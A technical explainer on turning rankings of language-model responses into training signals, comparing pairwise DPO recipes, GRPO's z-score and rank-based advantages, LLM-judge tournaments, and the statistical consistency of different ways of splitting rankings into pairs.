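# Rank-based advantages in preference optimisation, and what is lost when rankings are split into pairs

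## From preferences to a training signal

Preference optimisation trains a language model on judgements about which responses are better than others. Developers use it late in training, when the model can already follow instructions, to improve qualities that nobody can write down as a formula, such as the clarity of a summary or the tact of a refusal. The judge can be a person or another language model. In the simplest case, the judge sees two responses to a prompt and picks the better one. A judge can also rank four or eight responses, and the trainer then has to turn that ranking into numbers. Trainers usually split the ranking into pairs, but they can also write a loss for the whole ranking or give each response a number that depends on its rank. These methods produce different updates from the same ranking, and some discard information from the judge.

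The policy is the model being trained. Given a prompt x, it defines a probability distribution π(y | x) over responses y. The reference policy, π_ref, is the fixed model from which training starts, and most methods penalise the policy for drifting far from it.

### What a judgement contains

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number. Suppose it scores four responses to the same prompt, A, B, C and D, at 3.1, 3.0, 2.9 and −1.0. The first three are nearly level and the fourth is far worse. Responses that a judge ranks or scores together form a group, and K is the number of responses in the group, here four.

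A pairwise judgement of this group might be "A over B" or "A over D". The two have the same form as data, although the scores differ by 0.1 in the first pair and 4.1 in the second. The ranking A ≻ B ≻ C ≻ D (≻ means "is better than") contains all six possible pairs but also omits the size of the gaps. Pairs and rankings are both ordinal feedback, which shows which response is better but not by how much, or whether any of the four is good. Lambert (2025) points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the winner of a comparison only has to beat the alternatives shown, and sometimes all of the responses are wrong.

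With grades, the judge places each response separately on a fixed scale, say from 1 for very poor to 5 for excellent. A, B and C might each get a 4 and D a 1, which preserves the level of each response and the large gap before D but loses the order among the top three. A score is finer than a grade, so it orders the responses and, if it is accurate, shows how far apart they are. However, *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) notes that annotators often cannot tell how to quantify the success of an example, even on a coarse scale. According to Lambert, the common practice is to train on relative orderings and keep ratings as supplementary data.

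### Reward models: from comparisons to scores

Most scores of this kind therefore come from a model fitted to comparisons. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the standard pipeline, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers fine-tune a model on good examples, sample pairs of answers from it, ask people to choose the better one, fit a reward model to the choices, and train the fine-tuned model to produce answers that get high reward. For InstructGPT, whose methods it later reused for ChatGPT, OpenAI used about 33,000 prompts to train the reward model and 31,000 in the last stage.

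The fit rests on the Bradley–Terry model, a formula for the outcome of a comparison. It supposes that each response has a hidden quality, its utility u, and that the chance of preferring A to B is

P(A ≻ B) = exp(u(A)) / [exp(u(A)) + exp(u(B))] = σ(u(A) − u(B)),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)) is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. If the example's scores are the true utilities, a judge prefers A to B 52% of the time, barely better than a coin toss, and A to D 98% of the time. To train the reward model r, developers minimise −log σ(r(w) − r(l)) over many pairs, where w is the winner of the comparison and l the loser. The loss shrinks as the winner's score rises above the loser's.

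The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding 10 to all four scores leaves every probability the same. The zero point of a reward model's scale is therefore arbitrary. D's score of −1.0 means that D is worse than the others, but the negative sign doesn't mean that D is bad.

The Plackett–Luce model extends the idea to rankings. The judge picks the best response in the group, then the best of those that remain, and so on until one is left, and each pick has a probability in proportion to exp(u). Khetan and Oh (2016), in *Data-driven Rank Breaking for Efficient Rank Aggregation*, write it out for four items. With a short for exp(u(A)), and b, c and d likewise,

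P(A ≻ B ≻ C ≻ D) = a/(a + b + c + d) × b/(b + c + d) × c/(c + d).

With two responses, this reduces to the Bradley–Terry model. With the example's scores as utilities, the three factors are 0.36, 0.52 and 0.98, and the ranking has a probability of about 0.19. The order C ≻ B ≻ A ≻ D, which reverses the top three, has a probability of 0.14. A judge that followed this model would put D last in 97% of rankings and order the other three almost at random.

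### The objective, and DPO's shortcut

Given a reward, the aim of training is to make high-reward responses likely without straying too far from the reference policy:

maximise E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

E is the average over responses sampled from the policy. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy's distribution has moved from the reference, and β sets the strength of the penalty for moving.

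Rafailov and colleagues found a way to pursue this aim without a separate reward model. The problem has an exact solution: the best policy multiplies each response's reference probability by exp(r/β) and rescales, so that the probabilities add up to one. Turned round, the same equation gives the reward in terms of the policy,

r(x, y) = β log[π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + β log Z(x),

where Z(x) is the rescaling constant. Z(x) is a sum over every possible response, which makes it very costly to estimate. But it is the same for all responses to one prompt, and so it cancels when Bradley–Terry takes a difference. What remains is the loss of Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) on one pair:

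loss = −log σ( β log[π(w | x) / π_ref(w | x)] − β log[π(l | x) / π_ref(l | x)] ).

Each log-ratio measures how far training has raised or lowered a response's probability since the start, and the loss falls as the winner gains on the loser. A step of gradient descent moves the parameters in the direction

β · s · [∇log π(w | x) − ∇log π(l | x)].

Here ∇log π(y | x) is the gradient of the log-probability, the direction to move the parameters to make y more likely. The factor s is σ applied to the loser's term in the loss minus the winner's. At the start the policy equals the reference, so both log-ratios are zero and s is one half. With β at 0.1, s falls to about 0.05 once the winner's log-ratio exceeds the loser's by 30, and rises to about 0.95 if the loser's exceeds the winner's by the same amount. Rafailov and colleagues found that without this factor the language model can degenerate.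 But s depends only on the policy's own probabilities and not on how much better the winner was, so at the start "A over B" gets the same multipliers as "A over D".

### The policy gradient and its baseline

Reinforcement learning takes a longer way to the same objective. The trainer samples responses from the current policy, scores them, and uses each score to decide how hard to push. Leave the penalty aside and write R(y) for the reward. The average reward is the sum of π(y)R(y) over all responses, and its gradient is the sum of R(y)∇π(y). Since ∇π(y) = π(y)∇log π(y), this becomes

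∇E[R(y)] = E[R(y) ∇log π(y)],

which is the policy gradient. The right-hand side is an average over the policy's own samples, so a handful of samples is enough for an estimate.

The gradient estimate is noisy. If we again add 10 to all four scores, the preferences don't change, but every response gets a strong push upwards, including D, whose score is now 9.0. These surplus pushes cancel over very many samples, but not over four. To reduce the noise, we can subtract a baseline b and multiply by R(y) − b instead of R(y). This doesn't change the expected gradient, because the extra term is b times the gradient of the sum of all probabilities. That sum is 1 for any parameters, so its gradient is zero.

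The difference R(y) − b is a simple form of advantage, the signed number that multiplies the gradient of a response's log-probability. The update makes the response more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. If the baseline b is close to the policy's expected reward, a positive advantage means the response is better than what the policy usually produces.

### GRPO and the z-score advantage

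A baseline has to come from somewhere. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the algorithm behind much early RLHF, uses a second network, typically about as large as the policy, to predict it. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on training models for mathematics, replaced that network with an average. Its method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), samples a group of responses to one prompt (64 in the paper's own runs), scores them, and sets

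advantage of response i = (rᵢ − group mean) / (group standard deviation),

where rᵢ is the score of response i. This is the z-score advantage, and every token of the response gets the same value. GRPO adds the penalty for leaving the reference policy and a cap, inherited from PPO, which stops the push on a token once its probability has moved far enough in the intended direction. On the first step after sampling the cap has no effect.

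For the four responses the mean is 2.0 and the standard deviation 1.73.

| Response | Score | Score minus mean | z-score advantage | z-score advantage without D in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.1 | +1.1 | +0.63 | +1.22 |
| B | 3.0 | +1.0 | +0.58 | 0 |
| C | 2.9 | +0.9 | +0.52 | −1.22 |
| D | −1.0 | −3.0 | −1.73 | – |

These figures use the standard deviation that divides by K. *OR Else* (2026) warns that the estimate depends on this convention. Dividing by K − 1 instead gives +0.55, +0.50, +0.45 and −1.50, which are smaller in magnitude but in the same proportions.

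C ranked third of four, but the update still pushes its probability up almost as strongly as A's. This happens because D's low score pulls the mean down to 2.0, below the other three scores. Without D, C's advantage would be −1.22 for the same score. *MC-GRPO* (2026) calls such reversals sign flips and reports that they are frequent in small groups. In one of its cases, the advantage of a response with a reward of 0.5 changed sign when the group went from eight samples to four. In its experiments, final accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell as more sign flips were deliberately injected.

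The outlier also shrinks the differences among the other responses' advantages. *Dual-Channel Robust Group-Relative Policy Optimization via Advantage and Sequence-Weight Estimation* (2026) shows that as one score tends to minus infinity, its advantage approaches −√(K−1) and all the others approach 1/√(K−1). For four responses, these limits are −1.73 and +0.58, and the example is already close to them. If D had scored −10, its advantage would still be −1.73, but the difference between A's and C's advantages would shrink from 0.12 to 0.04.

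Reinforcing C is reasonable if the scores are accurate and the group is typical of the policy, because C is then well above average. But *CoRPO* (2025) points out that the group mean is only an estimate of the policy's expected reward, based on a few samples. Suppose the policy produces something like D once in a hundred attempts and otherwise averages 3.0. Its expected reward is then 2.96, and C, at 2.9, is slightly below that.

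The two operations in the formula also affect bias differently. A baseline that averages only the other responses in the group keeps the gradient estimate exactly unbiased, and Lambert shows that subtracting the full group mean gives the same advantages up to a constant factor, K/(K−1). Dividing by the standard deviation introduces bias because it gives more weight to prompts whose responses score nearly alike. In the table, A leads the mean by only 0.1 in the group without D, yet its advantage is 1.22, twice its advantage in the full group, where it leads by 1.1. Some researchers drop the division for this reason. In Lambert's view, doing so weakens the signal from hard prompts on which only one or two samples succeed, and those may be the ones most worth learning from.

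*DeepSeekMath* writes the gradients of ordinary fine-tuning, DPO and GRPO in one form, as a coefficient times a log-probability gradient. In fine-tuning the coefficient is always 1. In DPO it is the factor s, positive for the winner and negative for the loser, and in GRPO it is the advantage plus a term from the penalty. The paper has some evidence that the coefficient matters. On a model with 1.3 billion parameters, GRPO beat a method that also sampled from the current policy but reinforced every correct answer equally and ignored the wrong ones. The comparison covers only one small model and two mathematics benchmarks, and it changes both the sign and the size of the coefficients at once.

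### Three routes from a ranking to an update

The z-score needs scores, and a ranking from a human judge has none. A reward model supplies scores, but Choi, Saha and colleagues (2026) argue in *GOPO* that a model trained on comparisons learns mainly which response is better, so its orderings are more reliable than its gaps. Under Bradley–Terry, gaps of 0.1 and 4.1 imply very different win rates, but the objection is that in practice the gaps are noisy and poorly calibrated. A trainer who accepts this objection, or who has no scores, must compute the update from the order alone, such as A ≻ B ≻ C ≻ D.

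The common approach is to split the ranking into pairs, which Khetan and Oh call rank-breaking, and to train on each pair with a pairwise loss such as DPO's. Full breaking keeps all K(K−1)/2 pairs, which is six in the example. The pairs then count as separate judgements, although they all came from a single judgement.

A listwise loss uses the whole ranking at once. One example is the negative log-probability of the observed order under the Plackett–Luce model, and Rafailov and colleagues derived a version of DPO that minimises it.

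The remaining approach keeps GRPO and changes only the advantage. A rank-based advantage depends only on a response's rank in its group. Choi and colleagues space theirs evenly from +2 for the best response to −2 for the worst, so C gets −0.67 instead of the +0.52 it got from the z-score.

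## Obtaining a ranking of several responses

People can rank the responses, or a reward model can score each one separately and the trainer can sort them by score. A model can also read the whole list and return an order, or compare the responses in pairs. These methods differ in how many judgements they need and in the mistakes they make. Any mistake in the order directly affects the update.

### People

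A person who ranks K responses has to read them and keep them all in mind. Eight responses can be ordered in 40,320 ways, so even the most efficient sorting procedure can take 16 pairwise comparisons to find the right order.

Human judges also disagree. *MindTailor* (2026), a paper on emotional-support chatbots, cites a 2023 measurement in which human judges gave the same verdict on about 63% of pairs when ties were allowed, and on 81% of the pairs that neither judge called a tie. Judges are even less likely to agree on a full ranking. For example, two judges who both follow the Plackett–Luce model with the utilities of the running example (A 3.1, B 3.0, C 2.9, D −1.0) would produce the same complete order only about one time in six, because only D's place is stable. A ranking alone doesn't show which of its places are reliable.

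### Scoring responses singly or as a list

Scoring a group of K responses takes only K calls to the model, and the scores always give a consistent order. But the model scores each response in isolation, and the responses become more alike as the policy improves. *ArenaRL* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) repeatedly scored one group from a training run and found that the random variation in each response's score was about as large as the differences between the responses, so sorting the scores would give a largely random order.

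Coarse grading scales produce more ties. Wang, Song and colleagues (2025), in *TrustJudge*, had Llama-3.1-70B grade responses from 1 to 5 and also compare them in pairs. The grades conflicted with the pairwise verdicts on 23% of pairs, including pairs where the grades were equal but the comparison had a clear winner. This fell to 15% when they used a finer scale and averaged the grades, weighted by the probability that the judge gave each one.

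Scoring all responses to a prompt against the same criteria also helps. Hu, He and colleagues (2026), in *CE-RM*, asked Qwen3-Max to write criteria from the prompt alone and then score every response against them. Compared with direct scoring, accuracy rose by 0.6 points on a benchmark with two responses per prompt, by 3.1 points on one with four and by 3.2 on one with six. The benchmarks differ in other ways too, so these results only suggest that the gain grows with group size. With such improvements, single-response judges come fairly close to pairwise ones. Song, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *IRPM*, trained a single-response judge with 32 billion parameters that averaged 77.2% over four benchmarks, against 81.8% for the best pairwise judge in their comparison.

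A model that reads the whole list needs only one call and can weigh the responses against each other. Niu, He and colleagues (2026) trained such a model in *From Absolute to Relative*. It takes a fixed number of responses, so they split larger groups into subgroups. That brings back part of the problem, because first place in a weak subgroup means less than first place in a strong one. Song and colleagues add that a list judge's scores can shift when the set of candidates changes, so C's score could depend on whether D is on the list.

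### Comparing every pair

In a full tournament, the judge compares every response with every other, and each response's win count determines its rank. For K responses, this takes K(K−1)/2 comparisons, which is 28 for eight responses and 2,016 for the groups of 64 in *DeepSeekMath*.

The same judge can give different verdicts on the same pair. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two small OpenAI models compare pairs of good answers to 29 tasks, 50 times each. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts differed from the majority verdict. The rate was 6% or less for at least half of the tasks, but above 20% for more than a quarter. One judge also favoured the response it saw first, which won most of its verdicts in 21 of the 29 tasks. Yagubyan deliberately chose closely matched answers and the judges are now old, so a current judge would probably do better on ordinary data.

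A trainer can correct for position bias by showing each pair in both orders, as Zhang and colleagues do, which doubles the number of calls. Reducing random error requires repeated votes. Yagubyan needed an average of 11 votes per pair for the majority to match the 50-vote verdict 95% of the time. At that rate, comparing all 28 pairs in a group of eight responses takes 308 calls.

Votes are also least effective on the closest pairs. In the running example, A and B differ by 0.1 in utility, and paying for 11 votes and taking the majority would raise A's chance of beating B only from 52% to about 57%.

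### Cycles and their repair

Pairwise verdicts do not always form a ranking. Suppose that A beats B, B beats C, C beats A, and all three beat D. The first three verdicts form a cycle, so no ranking agrees with all of them.

A judge with coherent preferences can still produce a cycle. In the running example, a Bradley–Terry judge with one vote per pair would produce a cycle among A, B and C in 25% of tournaments, as often as a judge tossing coins, because the three are nearly level. In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) found that GPT-4-Turbo's verdicts on the answers of three models were inconsistent on 4% of prompts when the models were far apart in quality and on 8% when they were close. The weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo was inconsistent on 21% to 23% of prompts in both cases. Ties also lead to inconsistent verdicts. In the *TrustJudge* experiments,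 most violations were cases where the judge called A level with B and B level with C, but not A level with C.

Even a low rate of cycles affects many groups. Gupta and Kumar (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, had four judges compare eight summaries of each of 30 articles. For coherence, only 0.8% to 4.1% of triples formed a cycle. But eight summaries contain 56 triples, and between 33% and 67% of the articles had at least one cycle, depending on the judge and the criterion.

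A trainer who wants a strict order can apply the Kemeny rule, which picks the order that contradicts the fewest votes. With one vote per pair, three orders tie in the example. A ≻ B ≻ C, B ≻ C ≻ A and C ≻ A ≻ B each contradict one vote, so the choice between them depends on something arbitrary, such as the order in which the program lists the responses.

Now suppose the judge votes eight times on each pair and prefers A to B by 7–1, B to C by 6–2 and C to A by 5–3. The ranking A ≻ B ≻ C contradicts 1 + 2 + 5 = 8 votes. C ≻ A ≻ B contradicts 10, and the other rankings contradict at least 12, so the rule gives A ≻ B ≻ C. The table shows the win counts and their z-score advantages before and after the repair.

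| Response | Wins | Advantage | Wins after repair | Advantage after repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | +0.58 | 3 | +1.34 |
| B | 2 | +0.58 | 2 | +0.45 |
| C | 2 | +0.58 | 1 | −0.45 |
| D | 0 | −1.73 | 0 | −1.34 |

C beat A in their direct comparison, but after the repair the update makes A more likely and C less likely. The forced order hides that the judge could not separate the top three. It also weakens the penalty on D, the only response whose rank was clear. The unrepaired counts are much closer to the advantages from the original scores, which were +0.63, +0.58, +0.52 and −1.73.

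Gupta and Kumar checked whether an exact repair of this kind brings rankings closer to human ones. They used Kendall's tau, which runs from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for identical ones, to measure agreement on coherence. Compared with ranking by win rate, the repair raised tau from 0.571 to 0.643 for one judge, lowered it from 0.714 to 0.643 for another and left it unchanged for the other two. The rankings covered eight systems, so each change amounts to one of the 28 pairs switching order.

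### Ranking-based Reward Construction

*RRC* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) combines win counts, voting and repair in one training method, Ranking-based Reward Construction. The work started from a puzzle about generative judges, which are language models that write out their reasoning and then name the better response. A generative judge was clearly better at picking the better response than an ordinary reward model trained on the same preferences, but policies trained with the judge were hardly better than policies trained with the reward model.

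They blame how trainers turn the verdict into a number. Usually, the judge compares each response with one reference response from the current policy, and the reward is the probability it assigns to the token naming the new response. The judge's reasoning has already settled the verdict by then, so this probability is nearly 0 or 1. For a related judge that grades responses one at a time, 88% of the probabilities were below 0.1 or above 0.9. A, B and C might all get 0.99. The remaining variation reflects the judge's confidence in its verdict, which need not match how much better the response is.

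RRC uses only the verdict from each comparison, not the probability. In its first version, each response earns 0.1 for every other response in the group that it beats. The judge can vote several times on each pair, and a greedy version of the Kemeny rule can then remove cycles by accepting verdicts from most to least lopsided and skipping any that would close a cycle. In the second version, the trainer samples a set of anchor responses from the reference policy in advance, and each response earns 0.1 for every anchor it beats. GRPO turns these rewards into z-score advantages as usual.

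The factor of 0.1 would cancel in the z-score if win counts were the only reward. But policies that reason before answering also get a reward of 1 for using the required format. In a group of eight, a response that beats all seven others but breaks the format earns 0.7, less than the 1 earned by a response that loses every comparison but uses the correct format.

In a tournament without ties or cycles, win counts always run from K−1 down to 0 in equal steps, so they can't reflect the size of quality gaps, although Wang, Zhu and colleagues argue that win counts do. Counting wins against anchors can preserve the gaps, which makes the count closer to a score than to a rank. If eight anchors all had a utility of 2.0 and the judge followed the Bradley–Terry model, A would beat 6.0 of them on average, B 5.8, C 5.7 and D 0.4.

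The judges in the experiments were trained on HelpSteer3, a set of 40,500 human comparisons with written reasons. The policy, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, was first fine-tuned and then trained with GRPO on 7,500 prompts, with eight responses to each. It was tested on AlpacaEval 2, where another model compares the policy's answers to 805 prompts with those of an older version of GPT-4, and the win rate is corrected for length. The table gives the results for judges with 8 billion parameters. The number of calls per group follows from the paper's pseudocode.

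| Reward | Calls per group | Win rate, policy thinks first (%) | Win rate, no thinking (%) | Training time, policy thinks first (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward model | 8 | 33.2 | 30.1 | 8.2 |
| Token probability | 8 | 35.8 | 32.3 | 10.5 |
| Win count | 28 | 38.7 | 34.6 | 13.2 |
| Win count, 8 votes and repair | 224 | 40.0 | 34.8 | 15.2 |
| Eight anchors | 64 | 39.4 | 35.2 | 10.6 |
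| Eight anchors, 8 votes | 512 | 41.3 | 34.8 | 11.8 |

For policies that think first, win counts score 2.9 points higher than token probabilities, and anchors with voting score 5.5 points higher. A plain win rate near 40% on 805 prompts has a standard error of about 1.7 points, so chance could easily produce the smaller differences between the RRC variants. For policies that don't think first, those variants all score within 0.6 points of one another, and adding voting to anchors brings no improvement.

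The score of 40.0 was obtained with both voting and repair. Removing the repair lowered scores by 1.9 points with the 8-billion-parameter judge and by 0.6 with a smaller one. If the 1.9-point drop is measured from 40.0, voting alone reached 38.1, no better than a single vote per pair.

RRC uses many more calls than the token-probability method, so the gain could come from the extra computation. To test this, Wang, Zhu and colleagues gave the older method the same number of calls, using judges with 3 billion parameters. It reached 32.8 with majority voting and 30.1 when they averaged the probabilities. Win counts reached 36.4 and anchors 35.8. This is the best evidence in the paper that the comparisons themselves matter. Repeating a comparison with one reference response shows only whether the new response is better than that reference, while a tournament compares it with seven different responses.

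### The cost of judge calls

According to the paper, anchors reduce the number of calls from the order of m log m to m × n, where m is the group size and n is the number of anchors. In its main experiments, however, anchors required more calls, since eight responses take 28 calls in a tournament and 64 against eight anchors.

The figure m log m applies to sorting, which skips any comparison whose result follows from earlier ones. But the appendix gives the formula m(m−1)/2, and the pseudocode loops over every pair. The repair step also fits a full tournament, because a sort would skip the comparison that closes a cycle. The published procedure is therefore a full tournament, and anchors save calls only if n is below (m−1)/2. To save calls, a group of eight can have at most three anchors, and using eight anchors requires a group of at least 18.

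The reported training times are nevertheless shorter with anchors. Preparing the anchors in advance saves the time to generate them during training, but the judge still has to compare each new response with all eight. One possible explanation is that the judge can start comparing a response with the anchors as soon as that response is finished, while a tournament has to wait for the slowest response in the group.

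Wang, Zhu and colleagues prefer anchors from a fixed reference policy because anchors from the current policy would improve during training and so shift the rewards. However, GRPO removes any shift that is equal for the whole group, and fixed anchors can become too easy to beat as the policy improves. If all eight responses beat all eight anchors, every advantage is zero.

Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, measured a similar effect when ranking 22 models by comparing each with a single anchor model. The strongest model, OpenAI's o3, beat all the others on about 500 of 750 prompts, so comparisons with it on those prompts gave no information about the order of the rest. Mid-strength anchors produced the rankings closest to those from a full tournament, in which every model is compared with every other.

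In *Reasoning Arena* (2026), the judge instead compares each new response with the best, median and worst of the group so far, and these three are updated as responses arrive. This takes about 18 judge calls for eight responses and 186 for 64, whereas comparing every pair of the 64 would take 2,016.

Zhang and colleagues compared five tournament formats by training an 8-billion-parameter model to plan travel, using groups of eight responses. They measured how often judges preferred its plans to those of a strong commercial model. Before reinforcement learning, the win rate was 16.4%.

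| Format | Comparisons for eight responses | Win rate after training (%) |
|---|---|---|
| One anchor | 7 | 27.8 |
| Swiss system (responses with equal records meet) | 12 | 28.3 |
| Double elimination (out after two losses) | 14 | 30.2 |
| Seeded single elimination | 14 | 32.5 |
| Every pair | 28 | 32.9 |

In the seeded format, the judge first compares each response with an anchor, which the policy produces by always choosing its most likely next token. These results determine the pairings in a knockout, so that the strongest responses don't meet in the first round. This format used half as many comparisons as the full tournament and performed about as well. The test had only 250 prompts, which leaves an error of almost three points on each figure, so the order of the formats is uncertain.

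A knockout also distributes its comparisons unevenly. Four of the eight responses lose in the first round, and only their average scores from earlier comparisons determine their order from fifth to eighth place. This matters little to a trainer who wants only the best response, but it matters for a rank-based advantage, which uses every place.

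## Choosing which pairs to keep

A ranking of four responses contains six pairs, and a trainer who uses DPO has to decide which to train on. Many trainers keep only one. For LLM-jp-4, a recent family of Japanese language models, the developers sampled four responses to each prompt, had another model score them, and paired the highest-scored response with the lowest. According to the *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026), they also dropped pairs in which one response was more than 1.5 times as long as the other, to limit bias towards longer or shorter answers.

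Other trainers keep only pairs of neighbours in the ranking, pair the best response with each of the others, or keep all six pairs. The choice determines which responses the update pushes up or down. It can also bias what the policy learns, even with unlimited data.

### The first update

DPO pushes the winner of each pair up and the loser down by β·s, and s starts at one half for every pair. If we leave out the common factor β/2, a response gets +1 for each kept pair it wins and −1 for each it loses. The totals form the weight vector, which shows how hard the first update pushes on each response.

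| Recipe | Pairs kept | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best against worst | AD | +1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Neighbours only | AB, BC, CD | +1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Best against each other response | AB, AC, AD | +3 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| All pairs | AB, AC, AD, BC, BD, CD | +3 | +1 | −1 | −3 |

Keeping only neighbouring pairs is initially no better than keeping a single pair made of the top and bottom responses. If four responses are ranked A, B, C, D, then B loses to A and beats C, so its two pushes cancel, and the same happens to C. The sum (A − B) + (B − C) + (C − D) simplifies to A − D. In a group of eight, the trainer would process seven pairs, and the six middle responses would get no initial push.

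Pairing the best response with each of the others pushes B down as hard as D, although B is almost as good as A in the running example. A common variant, used by the developers of the chat model Zephyr, pairs the best response with one of the others at random. Zhao, Wang and Yin (2024), in *Ordinal Preference Optimization*, point out that this variant gives the same loss on average, with average weights of +1 for A and −1/3 for each of the others.

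With all pairs, the response at rank i beats K − i others and loses to i − 1, so its weight is

(K − i) − (i − 1) = K + 1 − 2i.

The weights fall in equal steps of two, whatever the group size. Each weight is twice the difference between the response's win count and the average win count. All-pairs DPO therefore starts with weights in the same proportions as GRPO's advantages when the rewards are win counts from a tournament without ties or cycles. The evenly spaced advantages of Choi and colleagues, from +2 to −2, are the same weights times two thirds. If both methods train on the same responses, their first updates point in the same direction, ignoring any scaling for length.

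The weight vector also saves computation. *GroupDPO* (Leng, Si and colleagues, 2026) first runs the model on every response without storing the values needed for backpropagation, and uses the resulting probabilities to calculate one weight per response. It then backpropagates through each response once. Processing the pairs separately would repeat backpropagation for every pair in which the response appears.

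A response's probability can change even when its weight is zero, because all responses share the model's parameters. It can also fall when the weight is positive. DPO's loss depends only on differences between log-ratios, so the loss can decrease while every response becomes less likely, as long as the losing responses' log-ratios fall faster. Leng and colleagues found that the preferred responses became much less likely during training unless the loss included a term that directly rewarded raising their probability.

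### How the weights change

Once the policy has moved, the pairs no longer count equally, because s is smaller for those that the policy already orders correctly. Suppose that training has raised A's log-ratio, multiplied by β, to 1 and lowered D's to −1, while B and C are still at 0. Now s is 0.50 for B over C, 0.27 for A over B and for the other pairs that are 1 apart, and 0.12 for A over D. In the same units as before, the weights become:

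| Recipe | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best against worst | +0.24 | 0 | 0 | −0.24 |
| Neighbours only | +0.54 | +0.46 | −0.46 | −0.54 |
| Best against each other response | +1.31 | −0.54 | −0.54 | −0.24 |
| All pairs | +1.31 | +1.00 | −1.00 | −1.31 |

With neighbouring pairs, the policy now separates B from C, so this choice only delays learning the middle of the ranking. With best against worst, the policy never learns the middle, and the single push, which separates A from D, is weakening. With all pairs, training first pushed A three times as hard as B, but the ratio is now only 1.3 because the policy has already learned most of what it can from the pairs with A and D. The equally spaced weights therefore describe only the start of DPO training. In GRPO, a rank-based advantage stays the same however well the policy has learned the order.

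### Which recipes recover the true utilities

The factor s also determines where training ends. If a judge ranks the same responses many times and sometimes changes the order, the opposing updates eventually balance. For two responses, this happens when the odds implied by the policy equal the odds in the training pairs. Keeping only some of the pairs can change those odds.

Take three responses, F, G and H, and a judge who follows the Plackett–Luce model. Let their strengths, meaning exp(u), be 2, 1 and 1, so that the true odds of F against G are 2. In 12 rankings, the judge would on average produce F ≻ G ≻ H and F ≻ H ≻ G three times each, G ≻ F ≻ H and H ≻ F ≻ G twice each, and G ≻ H ≻ F and H ≻ G ≻ F once each. Counting the kept pairs that contain F and G gives:

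| Recipe | F over G | G over F | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 8 | 4 | 2 |
| Best against each other response | 6 | 3 | 2 |
| Best against worst | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Neighbours only | 5 | 3 | 1.67 |

If we keep just the best and worst responses from each ranking, "F over G" enters the data only when F also beat H and G also lost to H. This selects the most lopsided rankings and exaggerates F's lead over G. Keeping only neighbouring pairs drops the comparison of F and G from exactly those rankings, so it understates the lead. With three responses, the two sets of pairs together make up all the pairs, and their errors cancel.

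DPO magnifies such errors because it divides the utility gap by β and then takes the exponential to get a probability ratio. If β is 0.1 and DPO fits the odds exactly, it multiplies F's probability relative to G's by 2¹⁰, or 1,024. The factor would be 59,049 if the pairs matched best against worst, and about 165 if they matched neighbours.

Changing β does not correct this in general. In the running example, best–worst pairs would raise the odds of A against B from 1.11 to 1.27 and the odds of A against D from 60 to about 200. The implied utility gap is 2.4 times too large for A and B but only 1.3 times too large for A and D.

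Azari Soufiani, Chen and colleagues (2013), in *Generalized Method-of-Moments for Rank Aggregation*, identify which ways of choosing pairs avoid the bias. They estimate the strengths by counting how often each item beats each other item in the kept pairs, then solving linear equations. The estimator is consistent if it converges to the true strengths as the number of rankings grows. They prove that, under the Plackett–Luce model, this happens exactly when, for every two items, the odds of one beating the other in the kept pairs equal the ratio of their strengths.

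Pairing the best item with all the others meets this condition. When the judge picks the best of F, G and H, the chances are 2/4 for F and 1/4 for G, and their ratio stays 2 whatever else is in the group. The same argument applies to each later pick from the remaining items. The pairs from all the picks make up full breaking, so full breaking is also consistent. Top-k breaking, which keeps every pair that includes at least one of the best k items, is consistent too. Adjacent breaking, which keeps only pairs of neighbours, is consistent only in the trivial case where all items have equal strength.

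Azari Soufiani and colleagues solve linear equations, whereas DPO minimises a logistic loss. *Composite Marginal Likelihood Methods for Random Utility Models* (Zhao and Xia, 2018) extends the result to estimators that maximise the logistic likelihood of the pairs, which amounts to minimising the same kind of loss as DPO's, with a free parameter for each item. For rankings from a Plackett–Luce judge, such an estimator is consistent if and only if the recipe pairs each item either with none of the items ranked below it or with all of them at equal weight. This weight can differ from rank to rank. Keeping all pairs satisfies the rule, as does pairing the best response with each of the others. Pairing only the best with the worst, or only neighbours in the ranking, breaks it for groups of three or more.

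Zhao and Xia also consider judges who perceive each item's utility with random error that follows a symmetric distribution, such as a bell curve. The Plackett–Luce model corresponds to a skewed distribution. Under some further conditions, which the bell curve meets, the only consistent choice is to keep all pairs and weight them equally. The consistency of pairing the best response with each of the others therefore depends on the judge following the Plackett–Luce model, and nobody knows whether real judges do.

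Azari Soufiani and colleagues tested their estimators on simulated rankings from the Plackett–Luce model, with up to 1,000 rankings in each data set. Full breaking had about the same squared error as a standard algorithm that fits the whole rankings, while adjacent breaking had a larger error. Full breaking recovered the items' order most accurately, and adjacent breaking least accurately. With 100 rankings of ten items, keeping the pairs for more of the top-ranked items reduced the error but took longer to compute.

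They then used 5,000 people's rankings of ten kinds of sushi. These data have no true strengths to compare against, so they treated the whole-ranking algorithm's estimate from all the data as the truth. In smaller samples, that algorithm approached this estimate fastest, followed by full breaking, while adjacent breaking didn't converge to it. The comparison favours the whole-ranking algorithm because the benchmark is its own estimate. They also note that the Plackett–Luce model fits the sushi data poorly, so even full breaking may not converge to the same estimate.

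These theorems assume many rankings of the same items. A DPO data set usually has one ranking per prompt, so the policy can learn the odds only by generalising from similar prompts. If the ranking comes from sorting a reward model's scores, the same responses always come out in the same order, so there are no odds to recover. The bias is therefore a stronger argument against best–worst pairs when noisy judges rank the responses than when a fixed reward model does.

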